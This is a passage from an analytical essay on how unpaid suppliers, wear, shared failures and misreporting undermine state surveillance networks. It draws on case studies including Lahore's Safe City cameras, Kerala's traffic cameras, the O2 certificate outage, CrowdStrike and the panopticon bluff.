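Even the reported number of cameras and the cost of the project vary. Anwar and colleagues give a planned total of 10,000 cameras, most newspaper reports give about 8,000, and an official document from 2022 gives 7,678. Dawn has put the cost at 12 billion, 17 billion and 20 billion rupees in different years.

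Huawei stopped maintaining Lahore's Safe City system on 1 December 2019 because the authority had not paid it, according to Dawn's *Half of Lahore no more on Safe City radar* (2020). The unpaid bill was 266 million rupees, about $1.7 million at the time and less than 2% of the project's cost by Dawn's figure that year. On 13 January 2020, Dawn reported that about 4,000 cameras, half the network, were offline. The authority's chief operating officer, Akbar Nasir Khan, confirmed that half were down. Sheikh (2020), in *4,000 Safe City Cameras offline due to lack of funds*, gave the same number three days later.

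The province still had money, but an official told Dawn that the finance department had kept the authority short of funds after the police and the civil service fought over who should control it. The head of the finance department denied this and said he had made extraordinary efforts to get money approved. Ilyas (2020), in *Punjab govt releases funds to bring 4,000 PSCA cameras online*, cited finance officials who said the authority had never replied when they asked what it needed for the year. By then the authority's staff had also gone unpaid. The government released 664.7 million rupees at the end of January, less than half of the 1.4 billion the authority needed each year.

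If all 8,000 cameras were working on 1 December, half of them failed within the 46 days between the stoppage and Sheikh's report, and the half-life was about 46 days instead of 2.8 years. The counts alone can't rule this out, because no published report gives the number of cameras that had already failed when Huawei stopped work.

A half-life of 46 days is very hard to believe as a rate of wear, though. At that rate, a network of 8,000 working cameras loses about 120 a day, so Huawei would have had to mend about 120 cameras every day before December just to keep up. Ordinary wear of 25% a year would have disabled only about 230 cameras by 13 January. The count also stayed at 4,000 between 13 and 30 January, when a 46-day half-life would have removed about 900 more, although reporters may have repeated an old number.

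Something other than steady wear must explain most of the loss. Many cameras may have failed earlier. The official quoted by Dawn said that money had been short since the fiscal year began in July, and counting from then gives a half-life of about six and a half months. Others may have stopped together because they shared equipment. ProPakistani reported that the network ran from 1,800 street cabinets, or more than four cameras per cabinet. Huawei may also have turned some off. The News Today's *Lahore 'safe city project' suffers setback* and Pakistan Link both reported that the company shut cameras down over a debt of 1 billion rupees. These are weaker sources, and The News Today seems to count the same 4,000 dead cameras twice.

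The speed of the recovery makes physical wear an even less likely cause. Ilyas (2020) reports in *Lahore's safe city scheme partially blinded by technical glitches* that the number out of order had fallen to 2,000 by 19 March. If both counts are right, about 2,000 cameras came back within seven weeks of the money's release, faster than one would expect if technicians had to rebuild each one. Many had probably lost power or a connection, or had minor faults.

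Akbar Nasir Khan was also trying to get money from the finance department, which gave him a reason not to play the problem down. His successor, Kamran Khan, who was running the authority by early 2021, had reason to minimize it. He told Zahid Ali, in *A blurred image*, that the reports of dead cameras were "baseless", and then admitted that about 1,500 were dead.

Lahore's sudden loss therefore seems to have come mainly from a supplier stopping work, perhaps partly from shared equipment, and only slightly from wear. This complicates the claim that unfunded machines fail gradually, because a supplier, like a soldier, can stop work abruptly over arrears. One official said that Huawei then raised its maintenance rate by 300%, a demand the authority's operating chief called a breach of contract. If the official was right, the company was using its hold-up power when the authority was least able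 to refuse.

### Lahore after the bailout

The authority spent the bailout on salaries and on repairs at sensitive sites, and it never caught up. By Ali's account, it kept paying Huawei in instalments, and the company often stopped work when they were late. Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* (November 2021) reported that nearly 100 trained staff had left, that the authority had hired no replacements since 2020, and that hardware and software were gradually failing. A month later Ilyas wrote that there had been no repairs in two years, which contradicts officials' March 2020 account of repairs. In September 2022 Dawn cited an official document in which almost all of the 1,000 face-recognition cameras were out of order. It put the share of all cameras out of order at 35%, but its figures, 2,500 out of 7,678, come to 33%. Five days later, *Two years on, safe city cameras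 still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022) quoted Kamran Khan as saying that about 2,000 were defective.

The Express Tribune's *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (2023) reported in June that Huawei had agreed to resume repairs, that equipment would arrive by cargo ship on 21 June, and that 6,500 cameras would be fully working by 14 August. But in late October more than 2,000 were still waiting for repair, according to the newspaper's *2,000 PSCA's cameras to be restored in November* (2023).

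The table compares the counts with what the decay formula gives for a network of 8,000 that loses 25% a year from 1 December 2019 and gets no repairs.

| Date of report | Out of order | Working | Working, by the formula | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2020 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 7,800 | Dawn |
| 19 March 2020 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,400 | Ilyas |
| 24 February 2021 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 5,900 | Zahid Ali |
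| 16 November 2021 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 4,900 | Dawn |
| 20 December 2021 | 2,200 | 5,800 | 4,800 | Ilyas |
| 8 September 2022 | 2,500 | 5,200 | 4,000 | Dawn |
| 13 September 2022 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | Ilyas |
| 27 October 2023 | over 2,000 | under 6,000 | 3,000 | The Express Tribune |

The formula fails to predict the collapse of early 2020. Its estimate for November 2021 is close, but probably by luck. By September 2022 an unrepaired network would have reached the end of its 2.8-year holdout time, yet Lahore still had well over 5,000 working cameras. Keeping that many working at a 25% annual failure rate would take about 1,300 repairs a year, and no report describes repairs on that scale. Either the authority repaired more cameras than the reports describe, or fewer than 25% of the cameras failed each year.

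The counts are too rough to settle which. Kamran Khan gave or confirmed all five counts in the table between February 2021 and September 2022. His number of dead cameras fell by 800 between November and December 2021, with no reported repairs. Comparing his first count with each later one gives half-lives from about two years to about 13, and if any cameras were repaired in between, they were failing faster than that. All of these estimates run to years, which supports slow decay in a network that still had some upkeep, but none of them measures a network with no upkeep.

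Khan blamed power cuts, which he said the backup generators could not handle. Power cuts would help explain why his numbers rose and fell, since a camera comes back on when the electricity does, but not why some cameras stayed dead for years. Neglect can also make power cuts worse, because a camera with a dead battery goes off as soon as the power fails. In December 2021 Khan was negotiating with a foreign company to replace the cameras' batteries.

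The reported number of failures also depends on how officials count. Khan told Dawn in January 2022 that 30% of the cameras had been offline "for long", while another official said that only about 2,000 of the 8,000 were working. The Friday Times' *Anarkali Blast Suspect Remained Uncaught Because Safe City Cameras Were Offline* explained that Khan's figure left out cameras cut off by weak mobile signals and power failures. A ruler who asks how many of his machines are broken might therefore get a lower number than if he asks how many are unusable that day.

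Khan also blamed the supplier. He said Huawei owed the authority five years of maintenance under the original contract and had not provided it. Officials inside the authority said Huawei stopped because the payments were late. Both accounts could be true, but the newspapers did not quote the company. Either way, the authority was still dealing with the consequences of a few months of arrears in 2019 four years later. Paying the arrears also worked less well than it had in Côte d'Ivoire. Punjab released the money within two months of the stoppage, but by then it had a quarrel with its only supplier, and it soon lost trained staff as well. As late as August 2025, the Lahore High Court heard that a significant number of cameras did not work and that roadworks were damaging the fibre-optic cables (Yasif, 2025, *LHC orders fix of Safe City cameras*).

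### How many cameras are enough

The formula needs a value for *K*, which nobody knows for Lahore. Kamran Khan told Ali that the authority could not watch more than 60 to 70 cameras at a time, so the city did not need all of them to work. If 70 were enough, the holdout time at 25% a year would be 19 years. But the city needs more than 70, because officers choose which ones to watch from thousands, and the rest record evidence for later. To trace a man who has planted a bomb, as the police tried to do in January 2022, they need working cameras along whichever route he took.

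The location of dead cameras can matter more than their number. In November 2021 Dawn's sources counted 530 offline in one police division, 280 in another and 33 on routes used by important officials. A ruler short of money can repair the cameras around his palace and leave those in the suburbs broken, as the authority did on a small scale when it repaired sensitive sites first in 2020. Each place therefore has its own minimum effective force, and the whole force fails as soon as one essential place falls below its minimum. A ruler who can still pay for a few hundred repairs a year may keep every essential place covered for a long time, if he knows in advance which places are essential.

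The minimum can also rise during a crisis, as it did in Iran during the protests of January 2026. If a fiscal crisis brings more people into the streets, *K* rises while *N*(*t*) falls, and the holdout time is shorter than the formula gives.

### China's ageing cameras

China has the world's largest camera network. Local governments bought most of the equipment, much of which dates from the mid-2010s, and are now short of money. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, summarising a Financial Times investigation, reported that local authorities were upgrading millions of old cameras with software that can search footage for a typed description or raise an alert when a crowd forms. OODAloop's *China Overhauls World's Biggest Surveillance Network With Advanced AI*, drawing on the same investigation, called the upgrade the most significant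 modernisation in years.

These cameras give a rough idea of how long maintained equipment can last. If first-wave cameras had failed at 25% a year without repairs, only about 8% would still work after ten years. Local police would hardly build an upgrade around so few, so the cameras must have been more durable or better maintained than that. They don't show how long equipment would last without upkeep, because China never stopped paying for upkeep altogether.

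The upgrades are modest so far. Nasha Niva, also reporting the Financial Times' findings, gave budgets ranging from $145,000 or less to about $1.45 million for 12 local tenders, against an estimated $44 billion for the first wave of cameras and infrastructure. The comparison exaggerates the drop because the $44 billion is a national total. But the tenders do show how a poorer buyer keeps old equipment in use. Some agencies kept their cameras and replaced only the servers behind them with computers that analyse video locally. The earliest upgrades went to dense city areas and the surroundings of military and government buildings.

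Tight local budgets explain some of this thrift. Pei (2025), in *Broke But Not (Yet) Bankrupt*, shows that income from land sales, on which Chinese local governments rely heavily, fell from 8.5 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.87 trillion in 2024. Local spending on domestic security fell by 0.2% in 2020 and 1.2% in 2021, then grew by 4.8% and 1.3% in the next two years. (Pei writes of cuts in three of the four years, but his table shows two.) From 2019 to 2023, security spending rose by about 5%, while spending on education rose by 20% and on social security by 38%. Spending on community services, which include sanitation and the upkeep of public infrastructure, fell by 17%. This pattern suggests that local governments did not put enforcement above everything else. The security figures cover all domestic security, though, so spending on cameras may have grown faster or slower than spending on police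 wages.

ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance*, which examined about 76,000 procurement notices from before the slump, found that surveillance spending already varied widely between cities. In 2018 authorities in Zhoukou, a city of about 11 million people, bought 270 million yuan of surveillance equipment and services, nearly as much as the city's education budget that year. One county in Xinjiang planned to save money by mounting street lights and advertising screens on its camera posts. Neither the notices nor Pei's data record how many cameras were broken at a given time, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the Lahore counts.

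Political alarm, more than the condition of the equipment, prompted the spending on new upgrades. The Decoder traced the upgrades to a 2024 directive from the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, after a series of violent attacks. A central government can get poor local governments to improve surveillance for a while, but some people go unpaid as a result. Pei reports that local governments delayed payments to private contractors and cut or delayed some civil servants' salaries, although Beijing officially ranks salaries second among its spending priorities, after basic welfare and ahead of operating costs. Under that ranking, officials short of money should pay technicians before buying parts.

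## What makes machines fail all at once

The decay formula assumes that machines fail independently, so it can't account for Lahore, where half the cameras were dark within weeks of the supplier stopping work. If failures are independent, the number of working machines in a large force is very predictable. In the example of 8,000 machines that wear out at 25% a year, the ruler can expect 78% of them, or about 6,230, to be working after the first year. The standard deviation is √(8,000 × 0.78 × 0.22), or about 37 machines, so there is a 95% chance that he would have between about 6,160 and 6,300. Wear alone could not realistically reduce the force to 4,000 in that year, because that is 60 standard deviations below the average.

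Reliability engineers do not rely on this kind of calculation alone, because a single event can disable many machines at once. They call this a *common-cause failure*. If a power station has two backup pumps, for example, one flood or one bad batch of oil can stop both, so the chance that both fail is higher than the two separate chances multiplied together. The simplest way to include such failures is to add a second rate, *c*, for events that stop the whole force. The chance of getting through *t* years without one is e^(−*ct*). If *c* = 0.1, or one such event every ten years on average, the chance of losing the whole force in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

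A shared weakness lowers the expected number of working machines after a year only from 6,230 to about 5,640, but the ruler would have about 6,230 nine times in ten and none otherwise. The standard deviation rises from 37 machines to about 1,830. Adding machines doesn't reduce this risk, because a force of 16,000 with one shared weakness has the same 9.5% chance of stopping. Doubling the force extends its holdout time from 2.8 to 5.5 years, but raises the chance of a common-cause failure during that time from 24% to 43%.

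The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, because the known cases came to light through failures and nobody has counted the networks that ran for years without trouble. The formula also treats the loss as total and permanent, but many real failures are partial or temporary. Recovery time therefore matters as much as *c*. If each event lasts a day, a force with *c* = 0.1 is out of action for one day in ten years. If each lasts six months, it is out of action about 5% of the time, and a challenger has a much better chance of striking during an outage.

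### Suppliers who stop over unpaid bills

The clearest case of a supplier switching off a state's systems comes from South Africa. A private company, Forensic Data Analysts, licensed software to the police for tracking exhibits, issuing firearm permits and analysing intelligence. In November 2017 parliament's public accounts committee told the police to stop paying the company because of corruption allegations, and on 4 April 2018 the company cut off all three systems, according to the South African Police Service's *Forensic Services* (2021), a presentation to parliament. The committee said it was shocked that one man could "switch off the criminal justice system", according to MyPressportal's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts Shocked at Forensic Data Analysts* (2018).

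The state's IT agency regained access on 9 April, five days later. Its chief executive said the agency had locked the company out of its systems so that the company could not shut them down again, according to OFM's *FDA will not switch off police systems again* (2018). But in January 2019 a court ruled that the company owned the firearm software, and the police went back to paying monthly fees. They stopped using the exhibit system in June 2020 and tracked evidence by hand. By March 2021 the backlog of DNA exhibits had passed 172,000, according to the Parliament of South Africa (2021), though the police also blamed a lack of protective equipment and the absence of a maintenance contract for their laboratory machines.

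A dictator can ignore courts, so the five-day recovery is a better guide to his position than the two years of litigation. He could seize any software already running on his own servers. He would have more trouble forcing a company to keep updating it, and he could not seize a service that runs on a foreign company's computers.

In the Indian state of Kerala, a much smaller debt stopped a larger network. Keltron, a state-owned electronics company, runs cameras that detect traffic offences automatically. Unnikrishnan (2026), in *Kerala’s AI camera project stalls as govt dues mount*, counted 726 cameras, 675 of them using AI. The state stopped paying Keltron after February 2025. At the end of June 2026, Jio, which carried the cameras' data, cut the connection because Keltron had not paid its bill, and pictures stopped reaching the control rooms. Pravasi Express reported that Keltron owed Jio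 only 3.5 million rupees, roughly $40,000, while the state owed Keltron more than 900 million rupees. Madhyamam, a Malayalam-language newspaper, put the state's debt at 520 million rupees.

About two weeks later, Keltron paid Jio out of its own funds and the pictures returned, Madhyamam reported in July. The connection went down again on 1 September, also because of unpaid bills, and by 20 September Keltron had withdrawn 140 staff from its 14 control rooms. By then the system had issued 3.26 billion rupees in fines, more than the 2.32 billion it cost according to Madhyamam. Even a system that raises money can lose its funding, in this case partly because an official held up the payments while he asked how Keltron had carried out the contract.

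Police in Raipur, another Indian city, had more warning. According to *Lights out on I-Day?* (Singh, 2026), the contractor wrote on 27 July that it would stop maintaining the city's traffic and surveillance systems on 15 August, after three missed quarterly payments. More than 500 cameras and 40 junctions were already affected on the eve of the deadline. Senior officers persuaded the contractor to keep cameras running in the main markets and on routes used by important officials. Elsewhere, about 390 traffic police covered some 50 junctions by hand. A deputy commissioner pointed out that the city had managed without cameras before, but a ruler who had replaced his police with machines would have nobody to send to the junctions.

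After the first missed payment, suppliers waited about four months to cut off service in South Africa, seven and a half in Raipur and 16 in Kerala. In Pittsburgh, a contractor switched off 27 of the city's 153 waterway cameras in 2014 over a maintenance fee unpaid since 2012, according to Campus Safety's *Pittsburgh Surveillance Cameras Shut Down Due to Unpaid Bill* (2014). All these waits are shorter than the 2.8 years that the example force could survive on wear alone, though the typical wait may be longer, since suppliers who go on working unpaid rarely make the news. A constant *c* describes this badly because the risk is small in the first unpaid month and rises as the arrears grow, which makes a cut-off more like a deadline whose date the ruler doesn't know.

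A ruler can prevent a cut-off by paying, sometimes very little, but has to know which small bill keeps the whole network running. In Kerala that bill was two contracts away from the treasury. Spare parts don't help when a supplier suspends a service. Domestic suppliers, even state-owned ones such as Keltron, can also cut off service because they have wages and subcontractors to pay. Bharat Electronics, a defence company controlled by the Indian government, stopped its data service to the control centre in Chandigarh when the city owed it more than 160 million rupees. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported that the cameras kept filming but the centre was not saving the data. The city later paid 70 million rupees of the debt. In late August 2026, 187 of its 2,130 cameras were out of order, according to The Tribune's *Of 2,130 CCTVs, 187 defunct across Chandigarh surveillance grid*.

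In South Africa, Kerala and Lahore, the state as a whole could have paid, but officials were arguing over a contract or a budget. These cases still show how suppliers respond to arrears, whatever the reason for them.

### Lost satellite and network links

Ukraine's army lost the use of 1,300 satellite internet terminals in October 2022 because it could no longer afford the bill. It had bought them that March to connect to Starlink, the service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and used them in combat operations. Marquardt and Lyngaas, in *Ukraine suffered a comms outage when 1,300 SpaceX satellite units went offline*, reported that SpaceX charged $2,500 a month for each terminal, or $3.25 million a month in total. In early October Ukraine asked Britain to take over the bill, but Britain decided it had higher priorities. The terminals went offline on 24 October. On the same day Musk said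 that Starlink would keep operating whether or not the Pentagon paid, according to The Kyiv Independent's *CNN* (2022).

The 1,300 terminals were about a third of the roughly 4,000 in use, according to a figure the commander-in-chief gave in July. Units had rotated them out beforehand to limit the damage. The account comes mostly from anonymous sources, although a senior Ukrainian official confirmed the outage, and nobody reported when service returned. Ukraine also had rich allies. SpaceX had been asking the Pentagon for more than $120 million for the rest of 2022 and almost $400 million for the following 12 months (Fortune, 2022). A ruler under sanctions could not expect help on that scale.

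A fiscal crisis makes this kind of failure more likely in two ways. First, the bill for the signal comes every month, and if it is in dollars, a ruler whose currency loses half its value needs twice as much local currency to pay it. Stockpiling terminals doesn't help, because they don't work without the signal. A state-owned fibre or radio network removes the foreign supplier, but drones and troops on the move can't plug into a cable. Second, the ruler may cut the link himself. If he shuts down mobile networks to disrupt a protest, he loses every camera that sends its pictures over them, as some cameras in Lahore do.

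How much a broken link matters depends on what the machines are for. Kerala's cameras stored about 20,000 traffic offences in their own memory during the July outage and sent them on afterwards, so the state lost little except time. Pictures of a crowd outside the palace, though, are worthless two weeks late, and a drone that needs a remote operator cannot work while the link is down.

### Expired licences and certificates

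Some software stops on a date fixed years in advance. A *certificate* is a small file that proves to other machines that a program or device is genuine, and it carries an expiry date. At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, the British mobile network O2 lost its 2G, 3G and 4G data services, according to the regulator, Ofcom. The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson traced the fault to an expired certificate in software it supplied for the network's core. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reported that SoftBank's customers in Japan lost service too.

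Daffron and Quantrill (2018) reported in *Expired certificates to blame in O2 outage* that the failure affected 25 million O2 customers and more than 11 countries. ITPro's *O2 outage* put the number of customers without data at 32 million, which probably includes people whose phone companies rent O2's network. ITPro reported that engineers restored 3G after about 17 hours and 4G after nearly 23.

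O2 was not short of money, and renewing a certificate costs next to nothing, but someone has to remember the date. A fiscal crisis makes a missed renewal more likely because the people who keep track of such things leave, as they did in Lahore. A ruler can reduce the risk by issuing his own certificates with distant expiry dates, but then a stolen certificate also stays valid for longer.

Licences and hosting contracts cost money. In Kochi, Kerala, the agreement for storing footage from about 400 police cameras expired on 31 December 2025. More than six months later nobody had renewed it, and detectives were going from building to building asking for private recordings, according to The New Indian Express' *Cloud renewal delay cripples Kochi's CCTV network, hinders crime probe*. Renewal would cost more than 70 million rupees a year, which the city police did not have. If the city had owned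 its servers, it would not have faced that deadline, but the police would have had to maintain them.

If a ruler buys his machines in one batch, their licences will probably expire together. The expiry then affects every machine on the same day, as a missed payday affects every soldier, but the ruler can read the date in the contract beforehand.

### One faulty update

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Computers that loaded it tried to read memory they should not have, crashed, and crashed again each time they restarted. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas* (2024) reported that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines, and that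 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online by 25 July. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) put the figure at about 99% on 29 July. Since the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, recovery was close to complete.

Many of the computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. A ruler who is short of technicians would recover more slowly than CrowdStrike's customers did. If one technician can restore 20 machines a day, 200 technicians can restore a force of 8,000 in two days, while 20 would need 20 days.

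A fiscal crisis can raise or lower the risk that all the machines fail at once. A ruler who has stopped paying for updates cannot receive a bad one, but his machines then run old software with known flaws, and an opponent who learns to exploit one of them can use it against every machine that has it. If he keeps updating but dismisses his testers, bad updates become more likely. Buying from a domestic developer changes little, since its programmers make mistakes too. The best protection is cheap and consists of installing each update on 100 machines, waiting a few days, and installing it on the rest only if the 100 still work.

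### AI models that a company hosts

Software that runs on an AI company's own computers stops when the company ends access. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI notified SpaceX, which had bought the programming tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying its models to the tool. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, giving the maximum 76 days' notice under the contract, according to its *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026). It said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and it used a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership. Developers would still be able to use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

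In this case, a customer with plenty of money lost access because the supplier distrusted the customer's owner, not because of unpaid bills. Programmers losing a favourite model is very different from a police force losing its surveillance, but a ruler who has just shot protesters has reason to expect the same treatment from a foreign AI company. A fiscal crisis adds the risk that he falls behind on payments. Hosted models usually charge by use, so his bill would be highest in the weeks when he has the most footage to search.

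Stockpiling works unusually well for AI models, because a ruler can keep a copy on his own computers. He still has to pay for the computers and their electricity, and his model gradually falls behind newer ones. A domestic AI company would protect him against foreign disapproval, but not against the consequences of failing to pay the company.

### Whether a ruler can keep his systems separate

A ruler could reduce the risk of losing all his machines at once by dividing them between two systems that share nothing, including suppliers, updates and networks. If each system has a common-cause rate of 0.1 per year, its chance of failing in a given year is about 0.095. The chance of losing both in the same year is then 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.9%, roughly a tenth of the risk with a single system.

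Splitting the machines into separate systems only helps if the surviving system is large enough by itself. If a ruler splits 8,000 machines into two halves and one half stops, the remaining 4,000 are exactly his minimum effective force, and he falls below it as soon as one breaks. To keep the full 2.8 years of holdout time, he needs 8,000 in each system, or 16,000 altogether. He needs fewer spare machines if he uses more systems. With *m* systems, any one of which may fail, he needs *N*₀ × *m* / (*m* − 1) machines, which is 12,000 for three systems and 10,000 for five.

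Each system also needs its own software, control room and technicians. If these cost as much as 1,000 machines, one unprotected system costs the equivalent of 9,000 machines, two separate systems cost 18,000, three cost 15,000, four cost about 14,700, and five cost 15,000. The cheapest protection, four systems, adds 63% to the bill. If the fixed cost is four times as high, the cheapest protection doubles the bill. No state has published figures for a whole enforcement network that would show which estimate is closer.

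The South African police provide one real price. The first phase of their own exhibit-tracking module cost 2.99 million rand, and users had tested and accepted it about two months after work began. Forensic Data Analysts was claiming 644 million rand for the rights to its three systems. The comparison is loose, because the new module replaced only one of the three and the police disputed the claim, but it suggests that simple software can be cheap to replace. The police could have had a replacement sooner, but in February 2020 they had promised not to develop any alternative until the two sides finished valuing the company's software.

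Separate systems may also share something that the buyer doesn't know about. Sky Mobile, giffgaff and Tesco Mobile all used O2's network, so a police force with O2 phones and Tesco Mobile backups would have lost data on both in December 2018. Checking for such overlaps takes skilled people who can look inside suppliers' systems, and a supplier may not want them to.

The suppliers, however separate, are also all paid from the same treasury. Dividing the force among them protects it well against a bad update or a forgotten certificate, because there is no reason for two systems to have the same fault in the same month. It protects much less against arrears, because a ruler who can't pay one supplier probably can't pay the others, so multiplying 9.5% by 9.5% greatly understates the risk that both systems fail. With several suppliers, he can at least pay one in full and let the others stop, provided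 that the system he keeps is large enough on its own. That requires buying and maintaining the extra machines before the crisis begins.

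## Who notices that enforcement has weakened

When a third of a city's cameras stop working, the technicians know, the ruler may not, and the public almost certainly doesn't. The claim that unfunded machines fail unseen doesn't distinguish between these groups. If the ruler knows about the failures and the public doesn't, he benefits because people keep behaving as if they were being watched. If he doesn't know either, he will make plans that rely on enforcement capacity he no longer has.

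### What a ruler can know about his own force

Soldiers who hate their ruler have good reason to hide it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this *preference falsification*, meaning the expression of a public preference that differs from one's private one. He used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everybody, including the rulers they overthrow. In his model, people choosing a side in public weigh the discomfort of pretending against the rewards and punishments, which depend on how many others are on that side. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is too small to matter. People who detest a government may therefore cheer for it as long as each expects the others to keep cheering.

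Armies can deceive a ruler in this way too. In early 1917 both friends and enemies of the Tsar thought the large garrison in Petrograd, the Russian capital, would protect him. They knew the soldiers grumbled, but soldiers always had. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled London that the day's disorders were "nothing serious". But the usual regiments were at the front, and their replacements were mostly new recruits whose mood was closer to the civilians'. These units fell apart when they met the crowds, and the dynasty was gone within four days.

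A central computer can contact every camera each minute and list those that don't respond, so a ruler could know the state of his machines better than any general knows the mood of his men, who can hide their opinions. He can also check the list himself by requesting a live picture from each of 100 randomly chosen cameras. If his officials claim that 5% are broken and the truth is 30%, he should get no picture from about 30 of them, and the chance of finding fewer than 20 broken is only about 1%.

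Counting soldiers is harder, because an officer can borrow men from the next unit on the day of the inspection. He may also profit from the false count, as Syrian officers did when they sent men home and kept the men's salaries. A contractor who bills for repairs he hasn't made commits a similar fraud, but a ruler can catch him from his desk.

The list of faults has two weaknesses, though. It counts a camera as working if it responds every minute, even if its face-recognition program no longer recognises anyone. It also shows the ruler only how many machines work. To judge whether he has enough, he has to know how many people would come out against him, and those people are hiding their preferences as well. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Replacing soldiers with machines would have given him a better count of his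 force without helping him judge how large a force he needed.

### How officials change the reports

Most rulers read officials' summaries rather than fault lists, and those officials have interests of their own. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials may suppress alerts when leaders demand stability and inflate them when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate how well the systems work.

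The mathematician Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, modelled how such distortion grows. Let *v* be the distance between the ruler's target and the real result, negative when the result falls short, and let *e* be the error in his advisers' reports. He sees only *v* − *e*, and he corrects what he sees:

d*v* = *α*(−*v* + *e*) d*t* + *σ* d*W*

d*e* = −*k* |*v*| d*t*

Here *α* is how quickly the ruler's orders take effect, *σ* d*W* stands for random shocks, and *k* is how quickly the advisers' reports drift from the truth. This simplest version applies while the lies are small. The error can only grow, because an adviser who has exaggerated can't go back to the truth without seeming to report a sudden disaster, for which the ruler would blame him.

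Putkaradze set *α* at 0.5 a month, so that orders take two months to work, and *k* at 0.05 a month. In his simulations, results improved for the first 10 to 20 months and then got worse for years, while the ruler saw little wrong. Suppose the target is 1,000 camera repairs a month. Under these equations, once the decline has set in, the gap the ruler sees is about a tenth the size of the real one and in the opposite direction. When technicians make 700 repairs, the reports show about 1,030, so the ruler thinks he is slightly ahead and eases off. Making his orders take effect ten times faster cuts the later errors only by about half.

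Asking more people doesn't help much either. With ten advisers whose lies grow at different rates, the average report still hides most of the decline. But the reports diverge over time, so comparing them instead of averaging them would warn the ruler, though the model doesn't include that option.

The model's numbers are largely assumptions. Putkaradze chose *k* by supposing that governments go bad over about eight years, roughly as long as democracies let a leader stay in office. He compared the model with Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, but matching one series is a weak test. The model is more useful for showing which assumption causes the damage. When he let advisers quietly take back small lies, the system usually settled near a small, steady shortfall, though a run of shocks could still upset it. An automatic fault list allows that kind of correction every day, because nobody's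 reputation depends on what the list showed yesterday. A ruler loses this advantage if he lets an official summarise the list for him.

A shortage of money can push officials toward either error. An official asking for funds gains by reporting every dead camera, while one who expects to be blamed gains by hiding them. These opposite motives may explain why Lahore's two successive chiefs gave such different accounts of their dead cameras. An officer with a padded payroll mostly gains by hiding the missing men while wages are being paid, since he would lose their wages if he reported them. If the pay stops, he no longer gains from the padding, but he still has reason to hide the fraud.

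### Dead cameras that still deter

The public often learns about unpaid soldiers before the ruler does, because soldiers complain to their families. Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, relied on soldiers' ties to the public. He told his followers that the troops were their brothers and that they should appeal to the soldiers' hearts even under fire. With automated enforcement, the ruler can know first, because he can find out which cameras are dead, while passersby can't tell by looking.

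After the government cut road safety grants, several areas of Britain switched off their speed cameras. Road Safety GB's *Cameras may have ‘deterrence effect’ even when switched off* (2016) reported that collision rates at Northamptonshire's camera sites did not change significantly, compared with the trend elsewhere in the county, in the four years after the 2011 switch-off. Cases of death or serious injury at the sites fell from 29 to 16. Drivers may have kept slowing down because they believed the cameras still worked, or the cameras may never have made much difference.

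Oxfordshire's council switched off every speed camera in 2010, with plenty of publicity. In *Speeding drivers revel in Oxford's great switch-off*, Hughes describes watching drivers on one road into Oxford pass a camera at well over the 30 mph limit. Two cameras secretly still had film for five days, so some drivers may have been speeding past a camera that worked. One reporter's visit is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that drivers respond to whether they believe a camera is working.

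*Reducing speeding via inanimate police presence* found that a realistic police cut-out, which can't stop anybody, reduced speeding on arterial roads. It is less clear how long such an effect lasts. *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*, a randomised trial by Barnes, Williams and colleagues of police patrols at 15 crime hot spots over 248 days, found that the best gap between patrols was four days. But people can see that a patrol has gone and may not know that a camera has stopped working, so the camera could deter for much longer than four days.

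A dead camera is unlikely to deter more than a working one, however convincing it looks. Reviews summarised by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, found that places with CCTV had 14% less vehicle and property crime and 20% less drug crime. They found no significant overall change in violence or in disorder, which is what a ruler in a crisis fears most. Tyler (2024) adds that the effects of perceived risk on crime are usually weak and that policymakers often overestimate them. In one study he cites, perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. All of this evidence concerns ordinary offences. Someone who expects torture for joining a protest may respond far more strongly to a camera than a driver who risks a speeding fine, but none of these studies can measure that.

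### The panopticon bluff

Anastasopoulos and Lian apply the same idea to AI surveillance and call it the *panopticon bluff*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. Because inmates never know when he is looking, they have to behave all the time. Similarly, citizens who think AI monitors everything censor themselves, so the state gets more obedience than its actual monitoring could produce. But people who obey out of fear also hide their grievances, so the ruler misjudges how much support he has. The more he has boasted about the system, the more support he loses when people see it fail.

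They also argue that such failures are unavoidable, even in a well-funded system. Any system that flags dangerous people needs a cut-off, and lowering it to catch more real opponents also flags more innocent people. Because real opponents are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct ones. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will flag roughly 10,000 innocent people along with the ten. The police can ignore the alerts, which leaves the state paying for a system it doesn't use, or they can pursue them and make enemies. Checking alerts also takes staff, and a ruler who automated to save on wages has fewer of them.

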